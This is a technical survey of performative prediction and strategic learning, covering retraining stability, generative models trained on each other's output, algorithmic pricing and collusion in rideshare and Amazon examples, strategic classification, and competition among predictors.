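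### Outside changes and arbitrary memory

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources:

$$\mathcal D_t(x)=(1-w_t)\,\mathcal D(x)+w_tP_t.$$

$P_t$ is a distribution that the learner can't affect, and $w_t$ is its share of the data. After each retraining, the distance to the current stable point is at most $(1-w_t)\rho$ times what it was before, so people who don't respond make retraining more stable. By the same calculation, the overshooting market, with $\rho=1.39$, would pass the test if more than about 28% of demand came from passengers who ignored prices.

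But the stable point moves when $P_t$ does. If it moves by at most 10 cents a round and the contraction factor is 0.6, the retrained price eventually stays within 25 cents of the stable point, since $0.10/(1-0.6) = 0.25$. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss relative to the moving stable points is at most on the order of a constant plus the total distance those points move. In their credit-scoring simulation, a larger outside share increased the extra loss when $P_t$ jumped at random every round and reduced it when $P_t$ stayed fixed.

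Their bound is much weaker for a learner that uses one data point per deployment and takes smaller and smaller gradient steps. It guarantees that the average extra loss vanishes only if the target's movements shrink faster than $1/t$. They don't know whether a better analysis would remove this restriction, but a learner whose steps shrink to zero will have trouble following a target that keeps moving.

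Farina and Perdomo let each round's distribution depend in any way on every decision so far. A no-regret algorithm still produces a sequence of decisions that no fixed decision would have beaten by much on the recorded data. This guarantee applies to the decisions in the order the learner deployed them, because drawing from them at random later could produce different data. A fixed decision is also an easy standard to meet in a drifting market. If base demand rises from 10 to 12, for example, no single price is right for the whole period. Lee and Zrnic instead compare the learner with a new stable point every round.

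### Which side leads

In most of this theory, the institution moves first and people adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how fast each side updates, and that the slower side leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it. If the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they benefit from choosing emails that will shift the filter in their favour. Ride-share drivers have done something similar by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, and then returning.

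In the formal model, the faster side updates many times between the slower side's updates, so it can get close to its best response. A slow institution can then use a derivative-free method to search for its best decision as leader, provided its loss after people respond is convex. If the institution is fast and the population learns with vanishing regret, average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads.

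Both sides can prefer that second equilibrium. Suppose an institution predicts an outcome by linear regression from uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, and the true weights form a vector of length 1. Everyone can shift their features by a distance of up to 2 to raise their score. If they all shift by $m$ in the most useful direction, refitting shrinks the weights to $1/(1+m^2)$ of their true size. The shift then raises scores by

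$$\frac{m}{1+m^2},$$

which is largest at $m=1$. A population that leads stops there, because further manipulation would make the institution rely less on the features. A population that follows takes the weights as given and shifts by the full 2.

| Who leads | Shift | Institution's loss beyond noise | Rise in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Population | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

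The example depends on the regression having no intercept, because with one the institution could subtract the common shift and lose nothing in either case. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, in a logistic regression where only people with a negative label manipulate their features, neither side does worse when the population leads. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better in some settings, and the two equilibria coincided when people could change their features only a little.

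A stronger objection is that the analysis treats the population as a single player. One applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the next model, so each applicant still has a reason to shift by 2. The benefits of leading therefore seem to require coordination, like that among the drivers.

### Several players in a changing environment

There is little theory for several players here. Brown and colleagues, Ray and colleagues, and Lee and Zrnic each analyse a single learner. Farina and Perdomo prove separate theorems for several players and for memory. They analyse one player's records at a time, so their proof should also cover the combined case, but only for the weak kind of stability that no-regret learning gives.

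For plain retraining without memory, the condition $r(\Gamma)<1$ on the reflexivity matrix is enough for convergence even when players retrain on different schedules, as long as each keeps retraining. When one player retrains, its weighted distance from equilibrium becomes at most $\kappa$ times the largest such distance among the players, and the other players' distances don't change. Once every player has retrained at least once, in any order, the largest distance is at most $\kappa$ times its starting value.

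Taking turns can also make retraining converge in a market that fails the test. If firm 1 in the overshooting market retrains first and firm 2 then retrains on the new data, the errors eventually shrink by about 10% per cycle.

When firms update at different speeds, the slower one can also become a leader. Suppose firm 1 rarely changes its price, and firm 2 quickly finds its best response, taking into account how its price affects its own demand. Firm 1's best mark-up is then 6.33 instead of the Nash value of 6.25, and firm 2 responds with 6.26. Firm 1's expected loss falls by about 5 dollars a day and firm 2's by about 100, so here too the follower gains more than the leader.

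A firm that has to learn its influence while passengers respond slowly must separate the delayed effect of its own past prices from the delayed effects of its rivals' prices. None of these papers shows how to do this.

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of changing environment, in which several players act repeatedly in a shared system whose state, such as the congestion on each road, depends on their earlier actions. Each player chooses a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The deployed policies also change the rules, meaning the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. For any fixed rules, the game must have a potential function, as the running example does.

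A performatively stable equilibrium here holds the rules fixed instead of the data. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the rules change gradually with the policies. Let $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$ bound how fast the rewards and transition probabilities change, let $S$ be the number of states, and let $g$ be the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. A player that deviates from a stable equilibrium, counting the change in the rules, gains at most

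$$\frac1{1-g}\Big(\omega_r+\frac{g\,\omega_p\sqrt S}{1-g}\Big)$$

per unit of distance between its old and new policies. Stable equilibria are therefore close to Nash equilibria when the rules barely respond. But with $g=0.99$, four states and $\omega_r=\omega_p=0.001$, the bound is about 20, in a game where the total discounted reward is at most 100.

The guarantees for learning depend on the algorithm. With ordinary policy gradients, an error from the changing rules remains however long the players learn. Natural policy gradients multiply the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its advantage. With them, the average gain from deviating over $T$ rounds falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so some round comes close to stability, though the last one may not. Under further assumptions, the last policy also converges, but the rate is unknown.

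Stronger feedback slowed learning in simulations of a congestion game and a game in which players should keep their distance from each other. Under the strongest feedback in the distancing game, ordinary policy gradients kept moving within a region instead of settling. Natural gradients usually converged faster. The environments' states depend on past actions, but their rules respond to new policies immediately, so the results don't cover a population that adapts slowly.

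### Generative models that train on one another's output

Developers of generative models play a game of this kind when they collect training data from the same internet. Most earlier work considered one model trained on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls the resulting loss of quality over generations "model collapse" and describes it as inevitable if training uses no real data.

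*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) analyses several developers who each start with shared public data and their own private data. In every later round, the developers pool text or images drawn equally from everyone's latest models, and each retrains on a mixture of the original data and this pool.

Suppose two developers each estimate a single number, getting 10 and 20 from their own real data, and then retrain each round on half real data and half pooled output from both models. The pool averages 15, so their estimates become 12.5 and 17.5 and stay there, apart from sampling noise. Both estimates are now more accurate if the true value is 15 for both developers, because each has indirectly used the other's data. If their users really differ, both models have become less accurate and more alike. With no real data,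 both estimates would move to 15 after one round, and later rounds would only add sampling errors.

Vu and colleagues derive formulas for this process in linear regression. They also observed both effects in experiments with language models, which learned concepts missing from their own data but became more similar in their performance on shared tasks. Drawing equally from every model is a simplification, since a popular model probably contributes more to the internet than an obscure one.

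*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) connects this work more closely to performative prediction. It studies two models that train on each other's output after human curation. It proves that if a feedback constant is below 1, a stable pair of models exists and retraining converges to it linearly, regardless of the update scheme. Interaction between the models doesn't prevent convergence if each round includes enough real data.

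*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) studies how the diversity of any number of models depends on the network of which models train on which others' output. The direction of the links matters even in the one-number example. If the first developer trains on half real data and half output from the second, while the second trains only on its own real data, the first moves from 10 to 15 and the second stays at 20.

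## Setting prices against competitors

The two-firm pricing example is a small version of a simulation that Narang and colleagues built from Uber and Lyft fares in Boston. In the full version, each firm sets a price at eleven locations. Its decision $x_i$ lists how far each price is from a nominal price, which is 10 dollars in the main runs, and its loss is

$$\ell_i=-\tfrac12 z_i^\top x_i+\tfrac12\|x_i\|^2,$$

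where $z_i$ lists the demand at each location. Demand responds linearly to prices. The base demand comes from the rides in the dataset for that firm, location and price range.

The influence matrices come from a rule of thumb. If a firm raises its price by 50%, it loses 75% of its demand and its rival gains 37.5%. Half of the lost passengers therefore switch to the rival, and the other half use neither service. At a nominal price of 10 dollars, each extra dollar reduces the firm's demand at that location by 15% of its base level and has no effect at the other ten locations.

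### Three experiments with Uber and Lyft

Narang and colleagues first ran stochastic gradient play, the adaptive gradient method and the derivative-free method from twenty random starting points. The adaptive method needed almost as few samples as gradient play, and both did better than the derivative-free method. As in the election simulation, the response was linear, which the adaptive method assumes.

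Narang and colleagues then compared the firms' combined result at each equilibrium with their combined result at the joint optimum. The losses are negative, so a ratio nearer to 1 is better. In the January 2022 version of the paper, the ratio was 0.899 for the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 for the stable one. The firms together gave up about 10% of the achievable result by competing, and about 17% if they only retrained. In the 2023 version, which covers nominal prices from 10 to 30 dollars, the Nash ratio stays at about 0.87, while the stable ratio falls as the nominal price rises. Both firms earned more at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. Lyft gained more than Uber, which Narang and colleagues attribute partly to Lyft's smaller base demand.

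In the last experiment, demand still responded to both firms' prices, but one or both firms ignored some or all of that response. A firm that ignored all of it always set prices from its base demand, so it overpriced even more than a firm that retrains on recorded demand. A firm that ignored only its rival's effect accounted for how its own price affected demand, but not for the passengers it gained from the rival's higher prices.

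| Who ignores what | Revenue compared with the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Uber ignores the whole response | Lyft earns more, Uber earns less |
| Lyft ignores the whole response | Uber earns more, Lyft earns less |
| Both ignore the whole response | at least one firm earns more |
| One or both ignore only the rival's influence | both earn less |

A firm that ignores the whole response charges too much and drives passengers to its rival, so the rival is better off than at the Nash equilibrium. A firm that ignores only its rival charges too little. For two equal firms at a 10-dollar location, without the goodwill penalty, the Nash fare is 14.44 dollars. If both firms overlook the demand they gain from each other, they charge 13.33 dollars and each earns about 16% less. If only one does, it charges 13.33 dollars and earns 9% less, while its rival responds with 14.17 dollars and earns 12%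 less.

### How far the assumptions decide the results

The Nash ratio follows almost entirely from the assumption that half of the lost passengers switch. Let $c$ be the share who switch. For two equal firms and a negligible goodwill penalty, the ratio is

$$\frac{4(1-c)}{(2-c)^2},$$

whatever the fare or the level of demand. With $c=\tfrac12$ this is 0.89, close to the published figures, and it explains why the ratio hardly varies with the nominal price. If a quarter of the lost passengers switched, the ratio would be 0.98, and if three quarters did, it would be 0.64. Nobody measured that share. The stable ratio also depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the only stable fare is the one at which nobody rides.

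The study measures prices as differences from the nominal price of 10 dollars, so its profit calculation is correct only if a ride costs the firms exactly 10 dollars. If a ride cost the firms nothing, the same assumed responses would give a Nash fare of 7.78 dollars instead of 14.44.

The base demand is also doubtful, because the study's data probably records price quotes rather than trips. The rides date from 26 November to 18 December 2018, the same dates as in *Rideshare Dataset with Missing Values* (2021), which draws on Kaggle's *Uber & Lyft Cab Prices*. The collectors of that data queried the two firms' systems every five minutes and recorded what a ride would have cost. If the study's file has the same origin, counting its entries shows how often a firm quoted a fare in some range, not how many people wanted a ride. Lyft's smaller "demand" may mean only that fewer of its quotes fell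 in that range.

Treating the locations as independent affects the numerical results more than the method. Passengers can walk a few streets to a cheaper pick-up point, which would make demand at each location more sensitive to its own price. The paper's code allows for such links between locations, but the paper reports no results with them. The paper also models only two firms, and some of the passengers who leave both might have gone to a third.

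The ratio also leaves out passengers. In the example of two equal firms, they pay 2.22 dollars less at the Nash equilibrium than at the joint optimum, where the price is 16.67 dollars.

The study therefore shows that the algorithms work in a game of realistic size, but it is weak evidence about Uber and Lyft.

### Learning demand without a model of the rival

In Narang and colleagues' work, firms that ignore their rival never update their base demand. A real pricing team would keep refitting its demand model to recent sales, which changes the outcome. Economists have studied firms that refit their models while ignoring rivals since a 1975 paper by A. P. Kirman, and *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) lists later papers on the harm that ignoring competition can do.

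Some pricing researchers had conjectured that a model that leaves out competitors might still work, because its estimates come from data collected in a competitive market. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) tested this idea mathematically in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. In their model, two sellers repeatedly set prices. Each fits a straight line relating its demand to its own price alone, then charges the price that would be best if the line were correct.

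A market from Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, is convenient for working out what happens. Production costs nothing, and the first seller's demand is

$$d_1=0.48-0.9\,p_1+0.6\,p_2,$$

with the roles reversed for the second. The Nash price is 0.40, and a single owner of both products would charge 0.80.

Hansen and colleagues, summarizing the 2015 results, explain that the outcome depends on what the sellers already know. If each seller knows the true slope of $-0.9$ and estimates only the intercept, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. The rival's price then acts like a change in base demand, and refitting the intercept corrects for it. This correction was missing in the Boston simulation. Suppose both sellers start at 0.80 and fit the intercept to the latest round. Each calculates an intercept of $0.48+0.6\times0.80=0.96$ and charges $0.96/1.8=0.53$. Both then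 charge 0.44 in the next round and 0.41 in the one after.

If the sellers know the intercept of 0.48 and estimate only the slope, prices converge to the joint-monopoly level. At a common price of 0.40, each seller sells 0.36. Part of that demand comes from the rival's price, but the seller's model leaves the rival out, so the seller concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. It calculates a slope of $(0.36-0.48)/0.40=-0.3$ and raises its price to $0.48/0.6=0.80$. At that price it sells 0.24, exactly as its mistaken model predicts.

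When neither number is known, the result depends on the early prices. Let $k$ be how much the rival's price tended to rise, in the data, when the seller's own price rose by one unit. The fitted slope is then $-0.9+0.6k$, the same kind of bias as when firm 2 copied firm 1's prices in the running example. If both sellers have the same $k$, they settle at

$$p=\frac{0.48}{1.2-0.6k}.$$

| How the two prices moved in the data | $k$ | Fitted slope | Final price | Profit per seller |
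|---|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | $-1$ | $-1.5$ | 0.27 | 0.107 |
| Independently | 0 | $-0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| Partly together | 0.5 | $-0.6$ | 0.53 | 0.171 |
| Always together | 1 | $-0.3$ | 0.80 | 0.192 |

Once prices settle, further sales can't correct the estimated slope, so chance events in the first few weeks can fix the price permanently. Cooper and colleagues point out that sellers can end up better off with the wrong model than at the Nash equilibrium. In the example, this happens when the prices have moved together.

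The formula takes $k$ as given. In practice, the sellers' own algorithms generate the data, so the correlation results from how those algorithms learn.

### How independent algorithms end up moving together

Hansen and colleagues studied this with bandit algorithms, which learn by trying prices and recording the profit. Their main example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In round $t$ it charges the price with the highest value of

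$$\bar\pi_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average profit so far at price $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of rounds at that price. The second term makes the algorithm return now and then to prices it has rarely tried. The algorithm doesn't observe the rival's price, and it treats the rival's effect on profit as noise.

Suppose there are only two possible prices, 0.40 and 0.80, in the same market. A seller's profit is as follows.

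| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

The low price is better whatever the rival does, so two well-informed sellers would both charge 0.40. But Hansen and colleagues prove that two UCB sellers converge to 0.80 when demand has no random variation.

1. In the first two rounds, each seller tries each price once. If they happen to choose the same order, both record 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they choose opposite orders, both record 0 for the high price and 0.240 for the low one.
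2. Either way, the two algorithms now have identical records. They follow the same deterministic rule, so they charge the same price in the third round and in every round after it.
3. From then on, neither seller sees what happens when the prices differ. Each only compares 0.192 with 0.144, and any misleading records from the first two rounds gradually lose their weight.
4. The algorithms still return to the low price occasionally, but always together. The share of rounds at the low price goes to zero.

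Random variation in demand can break this pattern by giving the two sellers different records. They then try the low price at different times and find that it earns more. In the main simulations, sellers chose among 91 prices in each of 2 million rounds, and Hansen and colleagues ran each setting 500 times. The signal-to-noise ratio is high when one round reveals a lot about the profit at a price.

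| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price of two sellers | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of runs at the lowest ratio and 69% at the highest. So more informative experiments left the sellers knowing less about demand, because both were running the same experiment at the same time.

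A little independent randomness removed the effect. When both sellers picked a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. But when one seller used UCB and the other immediately matched its price, prices were as high as they would be if both sellers had a single owner.

The theorem covers only two prices, identical algorithms and noiseless demand, but the simulations go well beyond these conditions. The time scale is a reason for caution, because at one price every 15 minutes, 2 million rounds take 57 years, and real demand would change long before that. It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain if the sellers changed their prices at different times.

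Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in the prices of 830 best-selling Amazon products. For each product, they compared the prices of the two highest-listed sellers with Prime shipping. The correlations between these prices clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by how much the daily number of new reviews varied, tended to have higher correlations and higher prices relative to other sellers.

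This fits the theory, but it also fits several others. For instance, two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler will change their prices together. The data don't include costs, sales, or which sellers used bandit algorithms. Pairs in which neither seller showed signs of reacting automatically to competitors had a median correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.14 for pairs in which both did. That makes simple price-matching software a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the sellers without those signs were using algorithms at all.

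Sellers have mixed incentives to fix the problem. At a common price of 0.80, a seller who learned the true demand could cut its price to 0.53 and raise its profit from 0.192 to 0.256, as long as the rival didn't respond. If both learned it, each would end up charging 0.40 and earning 0.144, less than the original 0.192. Hansen and colleagues therefore suggest that firms might jointly prefer to stay "willfully misspecified".

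### Collusion with and without threats

None of these high prices depend on a threat. In the classic form of collusion, sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut, so they have to observe one another's prices. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that algorithms using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that here takes past prices into account, can learn such strategies without instructions to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that high prices need neither punishment nor a mistaken demand model. It proves that prices end up above the competitive level if one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and the other then adopts any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. This holds even if the second seller's policy ignores past prices and so can't punish a price cut.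 Two strategies without explicit threats can even form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, with prices near the monopoly level. But the result depends on which algorithms the sellers use. When they all use "mean-based" algorithms, which favour the prices with the best average record, prices reliably converge to the Nash equilibrium of the pricing game in markets where customers buy from the cheapest seller. Regulators who look only for retaliation against price cuts would therefore miss some high prices. But if they treated every high price as collusion, they would accuse some firms whose software misestimates demand.

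### A checklist for a pricing team

Randomised price changes, carefully recorded, can protect a firm from all the errors above, whether they make its prices too high or too low.

What to randomise:

- Add a small, privately drawn random amount to the price on a fixed schedule, and record demand before rivals can react.
- With many products, vary their prices in a planned pattern so that one experiment covers them all. Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, did this for an online retailer over one month with a fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen subset of the possible price combinations.
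- Weigh the size of the experiments against what they reveal. Stern and Birge (2020), in *Dynamic Learning in Strategic Pricing Games*, note that varying prices also informs competitors, which can reduce the value of learning.

What to log:

- For every period, the price the algorithm chose, the random amount added to it, the price customers saw and the resulting demand.
- Rivals' prices at the same moments, even if the pricing model doesn't use them, and the times when the firm or a rival was out of stock. Fisher and colleagues used stockouts as extra evidence, because a stockout changes which sellers a customer can choose from.
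- Every change to the pricing software, since it can change how the firm's prices move with its rivals'.

Signs that rivals' learning is distorting the estimates:

- The slope fitted to all the records is much flatter than the slope fitted to the random changes alone. In the example, the first could be $-0.3$ when the second is $-0.9$.
- The firm's prices and a rival's are almost perfectly correlated outside the experiments. If the rival's price also follows the random amounts, the rival is reacting too quickly for the experiment to work.
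- The demand model's errors rise and fall with the rival's price.
- Estimated price sensitivity changes a lot when the team drops the first few weeks of data.
- A random price cut earns more than the model predicted. At a common price of 0.80, the mistaken model predicts that a cut to 0.53 will lower profit to 0.171, when it would really raise it to 0.256.

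## Classifying people who respond to several institutions

A pricing team mostly sees total demand, so it loses little by treating its passengers as a single group whose demand shifts with prices. A university or lender makes decisions about individuals, each of whom can change what it sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection $-1$, so once the institution publishes its rule, people change their features from $z$ to $z'$ only if this gets them accepted and the cost $c(z,z')$ is less than 2. The institution wants its decisions to match people's original qualifications.

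In the example of the university that rewards applicants for the books in their parents' home, suppose that applicants from homes with at least 50 books are qualified and that each extra book costs 0.1. If the university sets its cutoff at 50, every family with 31 or more books gets in, because buying 19 books costs 1.9, which is less than admission is worth. If it sets the cutoff at 69, only families that started with at least 50 books find it worth buying the rest. The university then makes no mistakes, but qualified families with fewer than 69 books have to buy up to 19 more just to get in.

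Hardt and colleagues showed that a single cutoff is the best possible rule whenever the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

$$c(z,z')=\max\{0,\;c_2(z')-c_1(z)\}.$$

The institution only needs to choose a cutoff on $c_2$, however complicated the true line between qualified and unqualified people is. The algorithm takes labelled examples, counts the errors each candidate cutoff would cause after everyone had responded, and picks the cutoff with the fewest. In tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

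### Why cutoffs break the smoothness conditions

If people care about their score rather than whether they are accepted, a quadratic cost leads to the linear shift derived earlier for university applicants. A person who gains $v$ per point and has a cost of $\tfrac c2\|z'-z\|^2$ for moving from $z$ to $z'$ will choose $z'=z+\tfrac vc x$. If everyone has the same $v$ and $c$, the sensitivity of the data is exactly $v/c$.

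Now suppose that people benefit only from acceptance, which adds 1 to their utility, and that raising a score by $d$ points subtracts $0.02d^2$. People then raise their scores by at most 7.07 points. An applicant who starts at 53 moves up to a cutoff of 60, but stays at 53 if the cutoff is 60.1. If 5% of applicants start at exactly 53, as can happen with whole-number scores, an arbitrarily small change in the cutoff can move the distribution by $0.05\times7.07\approx0.35$ in Wasserstein-1 distance, so there is no finite sensitivity $\gamma$.

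The jump disappears at the population level if scores are spread out. If 1% of applicants start within each point of the scale, spread evenly, the sensitivity is only about 0.14. Half of this comes from people who follow the cutoff up, and half from the few who give up and fall back by 7 points. But the convergence theorems also require a smooth and strongly convex loss, and the number of wrong decisions is neither. No-regret learning can be used when the data jump, but it guarantees only a stable mixture.

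### When the best rule is hard to find

Separable costs simplify the institution's problem because the same accepted profile is the easiest for everyone to imitate. Under other cost functions, different people may imitate different profiles. Accepting a profile can then help one qualified group while letting an unqualified group copy it, so the institution can't decide whether to accept each profile separately.

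Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the institution knows who is qualified and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. "Nearly optimal" here means within an error that shrinks as a power of the population size, so the theorem doesn't rule out efficient algorithms for cruder approximations.

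An institution could settle for local search, which changes the decision on one profile at a time and stops when no single change improves accuracy. The search must stop because there are finitely many rules and accuracy rises at every step. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search). In these problems, it is easy to check whether a neighbouring solution is better, but the path to a solution with no better neighbour may be exponentially long.

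The proof turns a known hard problem, local max-cut, into a classification problem. Local max-cut is like dividing the towns on a map into two groups so that moving any one town to the other group wouldn't increase the total weight of the roads between the groups.

- Each road becomes a qualified group and a larger unqualified group that would copy the qualified group's profile if the institution accepted it. The institution therefore rejects both profiles.
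- Each town becomes the profile of another unqualified group. The qualified people from a road can imitate the town at either end.
- Accepting a town lets in the qualified people from all its roads, at the price of wrongly accepting the town's own group. Accepting the town at the other end of a road brings in nobody new from that road.

If each town's group is half the combined size of the qualified groups on its roads, the gain in accuracy is half the total weight of the roads between accepted and rejected towns. A rule that no single change can improve then solves the map problem.

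These results concern arbitrary lists of accepted profiles, so they don't show that tuning a few weights in a linear score is hard. Finding one institution's best response is no easier with several institutions, since the others might accept nobody. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a performatively stable rule in the standard model. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect this may be easier, though they proved it PPAD-hard when the institution can also change people's costs, for example through audits.

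The amount of data needed can be an obstacle, as well as computing time. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of classifiers that stops being learnable once people respond, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal rule for every population.

### One application for two universities

When applicants send the same application to two universities, each university's weights also change the applications that the other receives. Suppose an application consists of a test score and a portfolio mark, applicants care about their scores, a point at either university is worth 1 to an applicant, and $c=0.2$. Each unit of weight that either university puts on a feature then raises that feature by 5 points. University 1's weights are fixed at 0.8 for the test and 0.2 for the portfolio. The table shows what happens to university 1's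 applicants as university 2 changes its weights.

| University 2's weights (test, portfolio) | Rise in test score | Rise in portfolio mark | Rise in university 1's score | Cost to each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.05 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 5.80 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.80 |

When university 2 moves 0.3 of its weight from the portfolio to the test, university 1's applicants gain 1.5 points on the test and lose 1.5 on the portfolio. Their score at university 1 rises by $0.8\times1.5-0.2\times1.5=0.9$. If university 1 keeps its old cutoff, it admits more people than it planned. If it has a fixed number of places, it raises the cutoff by 0.9 and admits the same people as before, so the applicants' extra work doesn't improve their chances there.

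This changes if some applicants can adapt more easily. A child whose family can pay for coaching might find it half as hard to change their features, and so move them twice as far. That child starts 5.3 points ahead of an equally able rival at university 1, and university 2's change increases the lead to 6.2. University 1 would not find the cause of the increase in its own admissions policy.

When institutions use cutoffs, a small change in one institution's cutoff can abruptly change the data another sees. Suppose two lenders each offer a loan worth 1 to an applicant with a score of 52, and raising the score by $d$ again costs $0.02d^2$. Lender 1's cutoff is 60, and reaching it would cost 1.28, more than one loan is worth. If lender 2's cutoff is 63, reaching both would cost 2.42, more than the two loans are worth together, so the applicant does nothing. If lender 2 lowers its cutoff to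 61, the applicant can get both loans, worth 2, at a cost of 1.62. Lender 1 then sees the applicant's score jump from 52 to 61, even though its own cutoff hasn't changed.

### Institutions that buy the same algorithm

In the last row of the table, the two universities have identical rules. Both reward the same changes, so applicants adapt the most and spend the most doing so. Employers can create the same situation by buying screening software from the same vendor. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that share an algorithm, see identical scores for each candidate, and must decide strategically whom to interview.

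When employers share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one is also more likely to be rejected by the others. If four employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about 6% of applicants are rejected by all four. If they all use the same score and cutoff, 50% are. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that this can shut some applicants out of the labour market, and that most earlier research missed the problem because it took the perspective of a single employer.

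*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that matching is more efficient overall when decision-makers' rankings are more correlated. However, inequality can grow if the rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. Auditing each employer separately could miss this difference, because measuring the correlation requires comparing employers' rankings.

### When people choose their provider

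People who expect a rejection may apply elsewhere. Each institution then learns only from those who chose it. Shekhtman and Dean (2024) study this in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, assuming that people can't change their features. Their main example is small digital loans.

Suppose a lender accepts all 100 of its applicants, and 40 default. It retrains and rejects those 40, who leave. Its next batch of data contains only the 60 who repay, so a rule that accepts everybody fits the data perfectly. If the lender adopts that rule, the 40 come back. Shekhtman and Dean show that naive retraining can cycle this way, even if the services see every user at some point. They prove that, for certain loss functions, training on a weighted average of all past data prevents the cycle. The weight of the 40 defaults shrinks each round but never reaches zero, so a rule without errors on that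 data has to keep rejecting those people. In the long run, each service is right about everyone who uses it, and unqualified people leave the system. The proof assumes that a perfect rule exists, which is optimistic for lending, where people with identical records can have different outcomes.

Users who want accurate predictions cause a different kind of selection. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020), in *Competing AI*, simulated predictors that start with a few random examples and then compete for a stream of users. Each user picks one predictor, and only that predictor receives the user's data. A user is $e^a$ times as likely to pick a given correct predictor as a given incorrect one, so users choose at random when $a=0$ and are 7.4 times as likely to pick the correct one when $a=2$.

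As $a$ rose, small differences in the starting data grew into specialisation. With four neural networks and five hand postures, each network became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. With eight networks predicting income, one specialised in men and another in women. None of the predictors was designed to specialise. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) also finds that competition alone is enough to make learners specialise, although adding a bonus for staying in a niche raised the specialisation index from 0.33 to 0.75.

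Specialisation makes each predictor worse for the population as a whole. For linear regression with users who always find the best predictor, Ginart and colleagues prove that the average error of $k$ competitors can be at least $2k/(k+1)$ times that of a single predictor, or 1.6 times with four competitors. Users may still be better off, because they can choose the specialised predictor that suits them. For nearest-neighbour predictors on the posture data, the accuracy that users experienced peaked at 16 competitors, because with more than that each predictor had too little data. The posture and income predictors started with only three examples each. The proven harm from competition shrinks as the starting sample grows, so established firms with broad data may specialise much less.

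### Better models can leave users worse off

In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), providers choose their predictions to win users instead of drifting into a niche. In the simplest example, the correct label is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the other 40%. Three providers compete, and each user picks one that predicts their label correctly.

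If the providers can't tell users apart, two predict 1 and the third predicts 0. The third provider wins 40% of the market but would get only about 33% if it copied the others. Every user can find a correct prediction, so the users' loss is zero, even though each provider is wrong at least 40% of the time.

Now a better model splits the users into two equal groups, one in which 40% have label 1 and another in which 80% do. The lowest error a single provider could achieve, called the Bayes risk, falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The providers still disagree on the first group, so every user in it can find one that predicts their label correctly. In the second group, all three predict 1, because a provider that predicted 0 would win only 20% of the group, less than the third it gets by predicting 1. The users with label 0 in that group are 10% of all users, so the users' loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

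In general, with $m$ equal providers and two labels, no provider serves a group's minority if it makes up less than $1/m$ of the group. Better models therefore hurt users when they shrink a minority below this limit. Further improvement helps again because it keeps shrinking the unserved minority.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment that used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to represent users. Three to eight providers fitted linear predictors to features from five pretrained networks. In a two-class task with five or eight providers, users did better with features from AlexNet, an older network, than with features from ResNet50, although a single provider would have made fewer errors with ResNet50. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50.

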